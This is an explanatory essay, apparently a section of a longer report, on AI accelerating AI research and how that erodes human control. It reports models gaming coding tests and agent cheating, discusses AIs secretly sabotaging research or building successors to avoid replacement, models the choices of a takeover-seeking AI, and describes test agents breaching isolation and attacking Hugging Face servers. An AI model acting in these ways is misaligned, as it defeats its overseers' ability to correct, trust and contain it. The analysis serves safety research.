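METR had already criticised Anthropic's handling of this risk in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate all of it. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR said that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but that evidence published since then had led it to agree that the risk was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

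The August risk report led to a similar dispute, this time about the acceleration itself. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

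METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

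Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up moved closer to 2 times over the autumn. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz, and the Haiku 5.5 card gave 1.7. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment came out the same week.

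Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already passed the threshold, since METR had found roughly a doubling and had attributed most of it to AI. The policy's wording favours her reading because it requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause.

Anthropic could also disagree based on other parts of the wording. The threshold concerns overall capabilities, while the index measures well-specified tasks. Anthropic also has to compare its pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic progressed faster in an earlier period, the speed-up under the policy would be smaller than 1.9. But if AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, the rate without its help was lower, and the speed-up would be larger.

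The available figures are too imprecise to show whether the speedup is above or below 2. Estimates of 1.7, 1.9 and 1.97 all fall within METR's confidence interval, which extends well to either side of 2. The evidence still justifies treating the threshold as close enough to act on, particularly because the policy allows Anthropic to rely on its expectations.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, did not directly say whether the company had crossed the threshold. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis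 in the coming weeks, covering where it stood against the policy and what new safety and security measures it was taking.

### What a speed limit can tell people about control

Faster progress leaves people less time to find and fix problems. Suppose Anthropic releases a new model for every 10 points it gains on its index, and testing each model takes three months. At 15 points a year, Anthropic would release a model every eight months and have five months to deal with whatever the tests uncover. At 29 points a year, it would release one about every four months and have only about a month. METR is concerned that a large acceleration could suddenly produce extreme and dangerous capabilities.

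But the speed of progress doesn't show who is directing it. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled while people still choose the direction of research and AI mostly assists them. AI could take over the research without doubling the pace if, for instance, a shortage of chips slowed progress. A threshold based on speed could therefore be crossed long before AI leads the design of AI, or never, even if AI does lead it.

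Judging by observed scores would also detect a speedup late. At METR's estimated rates, a month of accelerated progress adds only about 1.2 points more than a month at the old pace. That is less than the gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points that dprkay noticed between pairs of models that seem to be versions of the same underlying model, so a company would need several months of scores to be sure its pace had changed. Judging by expected progress, as Anthropic's policy allows, could give an earlier warning, but outsiders would have to trust the company's forecast.

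The effect on control also depends on whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research does. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between the two. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

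## How AI-led design weakens human control

People don't fully control how an AI model behaves even when they lead its design. They choose the data, the tasks and the scoring, but the behaviour comes out of training and sometimes surprises them.

OpenAI had a harmless surprise of this kind after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when ChatGPT began using the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional personality called Nerdy. While training models to play it, OpenAI had unknowingly given high scores to metaphors about creatures. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin", and the habit spread to responses without the Nerdy personality.

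Training can also cause misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what people intend, even if every training example looks fine. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports experiments in which models trained on behaviour that suited one context were tested in another where it was inappropriate. On gender equality, the rate of misaligned responses rose from at most 3.4% to at least 29%. Someone who read and approved all the training data would still have missed the problem.

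Human control is therefore partial to begin with, and AI-led design takes away more of it.

| | Human-led design | AI-led design |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the new model | People set it | People may set it in broad terms |
| Data and scoring | People choose them, often with AI's help | AI chooses most of them |
| Behaviour after training | Nobody sets it directly | Nobody sets it directly |
| Looking for faults | People decide what to test and judge the results | AI does most of the testing and judging |
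| Stopping the work | People can do it | People can do it, if they realise they should |

When AI designs AI, people mainly lose the chance to notice surprises and correct them. New models may arrive too fast for anyone to study, and people may approve work they don't understand. Faults may also pass from one model to the next, and the AI that checks a new model may have the same faults as the AI that designed it.

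### New models may arrive too fast

In November, OpenAI first looked into why its models kept mentioning goblins, but it found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4. It retired the Nerdy personality in March. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training on data with many mentions of goblins, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress them. A dangerous habit could pass to the next model in the same way.

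AI-led design would weaken human control further if it shortened the time between models more than the time people need to study each one. If a company started a new model every month and people took four months to trace a fault in one, the company would have started about four more by the time they found it, and each might have helped design the next.

An urgent investigation would probably have taken less than four months, because OpenAI at first saw no reason to worry about goblins. AI can also speed up investigations. Codex helped OpenAI compare training outputs with and without the creatures, and the comparison exposed the faulty scoring.

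Companies can also wait before using a new model for AI research. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to make such a delay compulsory. A long enough delay would give people time to study each model, however quickly AI had designed it. Speed weakens control only if companies refuse to wait, but a company that fears its rivals has a strong reason to refuse.

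### People may approve work they can't follow

If AI produces more work than people can read, they may skim it or ask another AI to review it. Over time they may also lose the skills to check it themselves. They still approve the work, but they no longer catch its mistakes.

There are signs that human control is already weakening. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that people are becoming less able and less willing to take real responsibility for model-driven research, and that he hardly reads raw code himself any more. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

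Supervising an AI agent is also hard work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that users have to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing the consequences. Developers mostly judge agents by speed and accuracy, and treat human oversight as a separate matter.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for declining attention among code reviewers in public AI software projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. If these figures described the same code, reviewers would be writing about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. But comments are only a rough measure of attention, and AI companies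 may review their private code differently.

Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that there is a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, a level of understanding below which human oversight becomes empty. They recommend regular tests in which people show what they understand without AI's help. According to Bodkin and colleagues, this proposal doesn't specify how a frontier AI company should run the tests or when a failure should stop its work. They try to fill that gap with "comprehension audits":

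1. Independent auditors with access to the company's internal systems choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a model learns.
2. The people responsible get short notice, then answer questions for up to about 90 minutes without AI's help. At least one of them has to understand each important part.
3. The auditors give the work a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
4. After a failure, the company pauses the work and any release that depends on it until the team has put the problem right. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

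The audit covers what a competent team should know, such as how its code works, why the team designed it that way and how it might fail. The audit doesn't require anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the whole field understands that poorly.

Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If people fail to understand a share *f* of the company's work, and auditors pick *n* pieces at random, then:

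chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 25% of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance requires 90 audits. Random sampling is therefore much better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than a single neglected project.

No company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak. A team could also understand its design well and still miss a dangerous flaw.

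A company could trust an AI-designed training method without understanding it if the resulting models passed good tests. People already take medicines that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work and are reasonably safe. This argument is good when tests can reveal a model's faults, but less convincing if AI also designs the tests, or if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

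### Faults may pass from one model to the next

OpenAI's goblins spread partly because it reused models' answers as training data. Some high-scoring answers contained goblins, and training on them made the models more likely to produce goblins again. Because OpenAI knew which words to look for, it was able to break the cycle by removing the faulty scoring and filtering out examples that contained creature words.

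A trait can also pass through data that show no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it "subliminal learning". Their basic experiment works as follows:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They train a "student", usually a copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
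5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it becomes more likely to choose cats.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen, a model that anyone can download.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports subliminal learning in Qwen for several more animals, using 10,000 number sequences for each set of training data. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when an opening instruction in both training and testing identified it as Qwen, and in up to 97.9% when the instruction identified it as ChatGPT.

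But the effect usually weakened or vanished if the instruction changed between training and testing. When the researchers told the student with the 50.4% figure that it was ChatGPT, the figure fell to 19.9%, and when they gave it no instruction, the figure was 12.9%. They found no effect for dolphins, or in the model Llama 3.1.

The result also depended on the training method. LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model with less compute, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when researchers trained the whole model. Nief and colleagues therefore regard subliminal learning as an unreliable way to pass on traits. They couldn't examine the GPT results in the same way because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

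Other follow-up studies suggest that this kind of transfer is more general. In the experiments in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers pushed a teacher model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The student model always picked up the same direction, even when the trait didn't show in its answers. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment passed to the student even when the teacher only scored the student's own answers instead of writing training data. This matters because companies already use existing models to score new ones.

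The risk may be smaller for a successor that a company trains from scratch. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. However, Draganov and colleagues (2026) found some transfer between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects. Companies also sometimes build several versions on one underlying model, which favours transfer.

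Developers may also find ways to detect or limit hidden transfer. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) warn that ordinary inspection of the data would miss it. But they found that the changes such data would make to a model match the teacher's hidden trait, so checking for that match might be a better test. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proposes a way to limit the transfer during training.

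A model could pass on honesty as well as faults to its successors, so inheritance doesn't always weaken control. Over many generations, the effect on control depends on whether people or AI can repair the losses.

### Small losses over many generations

As an illustration, suppose that each generation keeps an intended trait, such as honesty about its own mistakes, with probability 0.99. If nothing ever restores a lost trait, then:

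probability that the trait survives *n* generations = 0.99ⁿ

This is 0.90 after 10 generations and 0.61 after 50. In a similar calculation by Anthropic's Jack Clark, an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500 (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*).

Correction changes the result a lot, but how much depends on the kind of correction. Suppose first that each loss can be caught only by a single check, straight after it happens. If the check misses it, the faulty model becomes the baseline for the next generation and the loss is permanent. If the check catches 90% of losses, the chance of a permanent loss falls from 1% to 0.1% per generation.

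If people test every generation against a fixed description of the trait, they can still catch a fault in the next generation that they missed in the current one.

| Correction between generations | Trait present after 10 | Trait present after 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 61% |
| One 50% chance to catch each loss | 95% | 78% |
| One 90% chance to catch each loss | 99% | 95% |
| A new 50% chance in every generation | 99% | 99% |

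Over 50 generations, a mediocre check with repeated chances does better than a good check with only one. With repeated chances, the probability settles at about 99%, however many generations follow.

The numbers are invented, and real models don't lose traits at a constant, independent rate. A more capable model might hide a fault better, making each check less likely to succeed. The last row also holds only if a faulty model can't weaken the next check. If each model tests its own successor and the fault affects its judgement, later checks may be useless.

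### One fault can affect both the design and the check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI researchers could persuade a company that a dangerous successor was safe without meaning to deceive anyone. Their argument, from the UK's AI Security Institute, goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can safely test a very capable model by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
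2. Deciding what this evidence implies takes judgement, and people's judgement on such questions is systematically flawed.
3. AI trained to win human approval will make fewer of the mistakes that people catch, but may keep making the ones they miss.
4. Copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
5. A safety assessment that treats their findings as independent will be too confident.

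The fourth and fifth steps can greatly affect the risk. Suppose three AI reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. All three will miss it 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they always miss the same flaws. In the second case, an assessment that assumed independence would understate the risk a hundredfold.

Scientists usually correct mistakes like this when later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety researchers can't rely on that, because the experiments might expose a mistake only after the company had deployed a misaligned model.

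Bowkis and colleagues make their argument without an experiment, so it doesn't show how often such errors would happen. They do cite evidence that current models misreport their work. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to become harder as companies give AI work that is more difficult to check.

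Human researchers also share blind spots, so AI designers should be compared with imperfect people. A company can reduce its dependence on one model by using reviewers from another developer, hiding some tests from the AI that does the design, and planting known flaws to see whether reviewers find them. These precautions help most when the models make different mistakes, which a company would have to check because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text.

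### AI can do safety research too

AI-led design would be less worrying if AI improved safety as quickly as it improved capabilities. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that it might. The researchers asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known problems in small AI models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

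Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the results. They could see their scores on three to five safety benchmarks but not the test questions. The researchers hid another benchmark from the agents, rejected methods that significantly damaged general abilities, and banned the agents from copying answers from a stronger model.

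On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. These people submitted ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

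The comparison gave the agents an advantage. The people had up to eight hours to write an idea but couldn't test or revise it, while each team of agents was scored on the best of about 150 methods. Some of that best score will have been luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and improved the safety score, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

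Another experiment came closer to a model training its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so a high score is weak evidence about problems the audit didn't cover.

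Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But the agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, which also approved their code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating. The 2.4% therefore excludes any cheating that the model failed to recognise in its copies, which is the weakness that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

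These experiments are good evidence that AI can help speed up research, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. They are weaker evidence that AI could keep a successor under control without people, because people chose the problems and the tests. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with problems that have no such tests.

Chen and colleagues also expect safety research to fall behind in some areas. A serious failure may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a fix takes far longer than 30 minutes, while improvements in capability can often be tested sooner. They didn't test whether their fixes survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a real successor would go through.

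### How developers expect people to stay in charge

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Piper (2026) argues that AI companies intend to reduce human oversight. The companies want huge numbers of AI agents to do their research, and there aren't enough people to monitor the agents. People would end up reading AI-written reports about experiments they couldn't follow, and the next report would arrive before they had finished the last.

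Piper's title overstates her argument. People who rely on AI's reports but can still shut down the computers haven't irrecoverably lost control, although they may not know when to shut them down. Her date of "next spring" for this plan is also doubtful, because the OpenAI announcement she quotes gives March 2028 as the target for an automated researcher.

The developers don't deny the trend she describes. Piper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "As the systems become more capable, the results become harder to interpret". In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a better than 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor without human involvement will exist by the end of 2028. He says he reached this conclusion reluctantly and doubts that society is ready.

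Accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic of how people would stay in charge rely on supervision from a distance. OpenAI says its automated researcher would work under human supervision. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a future stage in which Claude starts most of the agents. People would then "steer by intent and monitor by exception", stepping in only when something seemed wrong. Bodkin and colleagues quote this description and his remark that Anthropic was pushing towards this stage.

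Piper and the developers therefore agree that people will inspect a smaller share of the work. Whether that is safe depends on how reliably exceptions reach someone who can act on them. If AI decides what to report, a fault in its judgement could hide the cases people need to see.

Outside evaluators could provide a more independent check, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give them access similar to an employee's. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, neither company has promised to let evaluators test whether its staff understand what the AI is building.

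## Whether an AI would want to build a stronger successor

If people supervise AI research less closely, what an AI would do on its own matters more. Many writers on AI risk expect a capable AI to make itself more capable, whatever its other goals.

An early statement of this view is in Omohundro (2008), under the heading "AIs will want to self-improve". A change to an AI's own software or hardware lasts, so a good one helps the AI to meet its goals for the rest of its existence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the general point that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a recent version. The argument has roughly five steps:

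1. An AI acts to achieve some goal that extends into the future.
2. A more capable AI would be more likely to achieve that goal.
3. The AI can improve itself or build a more capable successor.
4. The improved AI or successor would still pursue the same goal.
5. The AI therefore has a reason to go ahead.

"Want" is shorthand here. The argument doesn't require an AI to have feelings, only to act as if it were pursuing something.

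The fourth step is easy to overlook. Omohundro noted that many changes to an AI would be bad from the AI's own perspective. Bostrom argued that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. But in general an AI has reason to become more capable and to keep its goals, and the standard argument works only if it can do both.

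### Salib's objection

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI usually couldn't both build a stronger successor and guarantee that successor's goals. Without that guarantee, the AI would face the same danger from its successor that people face from AI. The Institute for Law & AI reposted the paper in August 2026, but Salib wrote the first version in May 2023 and the text dates from May 2024, so its examples involve much weaker models than today's.

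Suppose an AI's goal is to make paper clips, and it builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI might take apart the computers its creator runs on, and resist when the creator tries to stop it. The two might become rivals even if the creator gives the stronger AI its own goal. Training normally rewards an AI for what it does itself, so the creator may have learned to value only the paper clips it makes. A successor with a copy of that goal would value only the paper clips the successor makes, so it would compete with its creator for metal.

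An AI may also learn a different goal from the one its developers reward. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training, there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless.

In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. Its successor, trained with the same reward, might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would see it as a dangerous failure.

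The first AI would have to find its real goal among the billions of numbers in its own network to pass it on, and nobody knew how to do that when Salib wrote. He concludes that aligning a successor (making it pursue the intended goals) is about as hard for an AI as for people.

Some readers objected that an AI could change itself instead of building a separate successor. Peter Salib replied in an online comment that the changed AI, like a successor, might not share the original's goals, and would then not want to change back. He revised his paper to cover this case.

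### What the objection needs

An AI would hold back from building a stronger successor for the reason Salib gives only if it has goals of its own, understands that a successor might not share them, cannot solve the alignment problem for itself, and is able to refuse the work. If, for illustration, each condition had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four holding would be only about 41%.

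An AI that is only trying to finish its current task has no lasting goals for a stronger successor to threaten. Salib acknowledges that people might use narrow, tool-like AI to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger, but his argument doesn't apply to such tools.

Whether an AI understands the danger in time depends on the order in which it gains three abilities.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does |
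|---|---|
| Understanding the danger, improving itself, aligning a successor | Waits until it has solved alignment |
| Understanding the danger, aligning a successor, improving itself | Has to solve both problems before it improves |
| Improving itself, understanding the danger, aligning a successor | Improves for a while, then stops until it has solved alignment |
| Improving itself, aligning a successor, understanding the danger | Improves without stopping |
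| Aligning a successor first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely, because most people can understand why a stronger AI might be dangerous, few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He also argues that an AI couldn't deliberately improve itself without some awareness of its goals.

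People can define what counts as an improvement, as they did for AlphaEvolve. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) warned that dangerous self-improvement could begin in a system that was good at writing code but not much else.

Salib reports that GPT-4 could explain why an AI might have reason to fear a stronger one. Models much more capable than GPT-4 have since helped to train stronger ones, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in the experiment with an early Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that understanding the argument won't be enough to make a model refuse. It doesn't refute Salib, because people directed the work and Sonnet couldn't have built a successor alone.

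If an AI could solve the alignment problem for itself, it could improve freely, and its successors would serve its goals whether or not people shared them. Salib finds some comfort even in this case, because if alignment is easier than improving AI, people, who can already improve AI, would probably solve it soon too. This argument depends on alignment being about as hard for people as for AI.

The ability to refuse may be the hardest condition to meet. A developer can retrain a model that openly refuses, or give the work to another model. Salib suggests that AIs might instead resist in secret by spoiling data, adding bugs or producing false results to mislead researchers. This might delay a dangerous successor, but an AI secretly sabotaging research would already be a serious control problem.

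### Developers can order the work

An AI can lead the design of a successor without wanting one. If OpenAI builds its planned automated researcher, OpenAI will decide whether to put it to work.

Salib accepts this limit on his argument. He predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, but only "if AIs have their way". He warned that people could waste this opportunity by pushing AI beyond human ability themselves. The lack of a plateau so far isn't a fair test of his prediction, because people still direct the research.

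Developers can also look for a willing model. If each model has a 90% chance of refusing to work on a successor, and the refusals are independent, a developer who tries ten models has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one that agrees. Models with similar training would tend to give the same answer, which lowers the chance. But the developer can also train a model to stop refusing, and has a strong commercial reason to do so.

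### Aligning a near-copy

An AI might find alignment easier than people do if its successor were almost a copy of itself. People have to get their goals into a machine, but a copy would already have the AI's goals. The AI would only have to avoid disturbing them while improving the copy, and it might manage that without knowing where in the network they are. Hidden traits also seem to pass most easily between models built from the same original model. The AI could make a small change, compare the copy's behaviour with its own, and delete the copy if anything important had changed.

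Salib would answer that a better AI has to find better strategies, and that training can turn a new strategy into a new goal. Small changes can also add up over many generations, and a copy that detected a test might hide a changed goal. But this answer is less convincing when each step is small, because the creator and the copy would be almost equally capable, and the creator would have a good chance of noticing a change and stopping the copy.

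The danger that copies will compete also depends on what the AI values. If it wanted there to be as many paper clips as possible, no matter who made them, an exact copy would be an ally. Bostrom argued that software agents might not care much about the survival of any particular copy, as long as something continued to pursue their goals.

Salib thinks goals that refer to the AI itself are more likely, because an AI would learn almost nothing from a reward for every paper clip made anywhere in the world. This is a good point about rewards, but Salib also argues that an AI may learn a goal that differs from its reward, so the point doesn't show that most AIs would see their copies as rivals.

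The obstacle may also be smallest for the AIs that people should worry about most. Bostrom thinks an AI with a simple goal, such as making paper clips, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. If simple goals are also easier to preserve, an AI that cared only about paper clips would have less reason to hesitate before building a stronger successor than an AI with human-like values would.

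### Improvements that leave the goals alone

Some ways of becoming more capable carry little risk of changing the AI's goals. Turchin's paper distinguishes many kinds of self-improvement, and the table shows those most relevant to this question.

| Kind of improvement | Example | What could go wrong for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Running on more computers or specialised chips | A large order of chips might reveal what it was doing |
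| Learning | Reading, practising, running experiments | New knowledge might change how it interprets its goal |
| Extra programs | Writing a tool for a particular task | The tool might begin to act as an agent |
| More AIs | Running many copies of itself | The copies might fight one another |
| Core code | Replacing its main method of reasoning | It might crash, or create a successor it couldn't switch off |
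| Goals | Encoding its final goal in a new way | An error might be permanent, because the changed AI wouldn't want to correct it |

Turchin calls gradual changes to an AI, such as learning and adding computers, "evolution", and radical changes to its core "revolution". A program can't safely rewrite the part of itself that is running, so a revolution would probably require a new version on another computer. The old version would have to test the new one for faults and loyalty, and be able to shut it down. Turchin calls this the "parent and child" problem and says the parent would have to solve AI safety again. He anticipated the difficulty Salib later described, but thought an AI could avoid much of it by choosing evolution.

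He also thought that an AI could get far without repeated self-redesign. He counted about 30 kinds and sub-kinds of improvement and assumed that each would double the AI's ability:

total gain = 2³⁰ ≈ 1 billion

This number deserves little weight. Turchin assumes the doublings, and they multiply only if each improvement works independently of the others. His 30 improvements also include radical changes that a cautious AI would avoid. If only ten applied, the gain would be about 1,000-fold. But the reply to Salib requires only a few useful improvements that don't change the AI's goals.

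Salib accepts that better hardware is a fairly safe improvement for an AI, but he thinks the AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would have a good chance of noticing. An AI doesn't need a factory, though, if it can use existing computers. Salib also thinks that even running much faster might change an AI's priorities. His case against making large numbers of copies is better, because big groups such as companies and governments often act in ways that none of their members intended.

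Learning is a more difficult case because, as Turchin recognised, a neural network that learns through training also changes its own program, which might alter its goals. Notes, better tools and extra computing time don't change the network, so an AI that relied on them would become more capable without designing a new model.

### When the risk is worth taking

Even an AI that couldn't trust its successor might build one if the alternative was worse. Turchin gives a rule for an AI that is trying to take over from people and cares only about its overall chance of success. It would avoid extensive self-improvement if:

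*p*₁ > *p*₂ × *p*₃

Here *p*₁ is the AI's chance of success without the improvement, *p*₂ is its chance with the improvement, and *p*₃ is the chance that the improvement doesn't destroy the AI. The same rule can express Salib's worry for any goal if *p*₃ is instead the chance that the successor keeps the AI's goal.

Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of achieving its goal without a successor. A loyal successor would have a 90% chance, but there is a 50% chance that the successor will be loyal. Building the successor gives the AI a 45% chance, so it should wait. If a rival is about to replace the AI, the AI's chance without a successor might fall to 10%. It should then build the successor, even though the chance that the successor will be loyal is still 50%.

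Most AI models face replacement. Salib points out that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and he treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. But it is also a reason for an AI to build its own successor quickly. Turchin expected AIs to attempt radical changes mainly when they were at risk of termination.

Competing AIs could also push one another into taking the risk. Salib thinks they might agree to hold back more easily than people do. There would be few of them at first, exact copies might predict each other's choices, and AIs might show one another their code to prove their intentions. But he admits that an AI might not understand another's code. If it could understand the code well enough to trust the other AI's plans, it might also be able to check whether a successor shared its goals, which would remove its reason to hold back. Exact copies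 avoid this problem, but AIs from rival companies would not be copies, and people would keep building new ones that might not join the agreement.

### An AI acting alone and a planned research programme

Salib's argument is most persuasive for an AI that could redesign itself in secret, without being asked. Such an AI would have good reason to start with more computing power, better tools and small changes. It would put off building a radically different successor until it could align one or was running out of time. A sudden leap by an AI acting alone is therefore less likely than the standard argument implies, though nobody knows by how much. On Lawfare's podcast, Salib said only that the danger should be "somewhat lower" if AIs understand the risk before they can improve themselves.

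The argument gives much less reason to expect a company's planned research programme to stall, because the company decides to start the work and can choose or train models that will do it. But it gives the company a reason to check the work carefully. An AI that feared a successor with different goals might sabotage the project or quietly pass its own goals on to the successor. The company might eventually notice sabotage because the research would go badly, but if the AI passed on its own goals, the project would appear to have succeeded.

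## How control could be lost without AI designing AI

One way to test whether losing control requires AI-led design is to look for routes that don't involve it. The natural place to start is with the incidents in 2026 when several models broke out of their tests and into other organisations' computers.

Three questions help to tell a frightening incident from a lasting loss:

- Did the system act outside its limits?
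- Could people stop it?
- Could it have kept going without human help?

In a containment failure, people can still stop the system and repair the damage. Control is lost when people can't stop the system and it keeps running, either because it can run without them or because they have come to depend on it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

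The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They took full control of one server and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left messages for one another during training and reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI noticed in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how far it went |
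| July 4–8 | Overloaded a shared service, then set up a new message board | Rebuilt the service, which wiped the old message board, and restarted the tests |
| July 10–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
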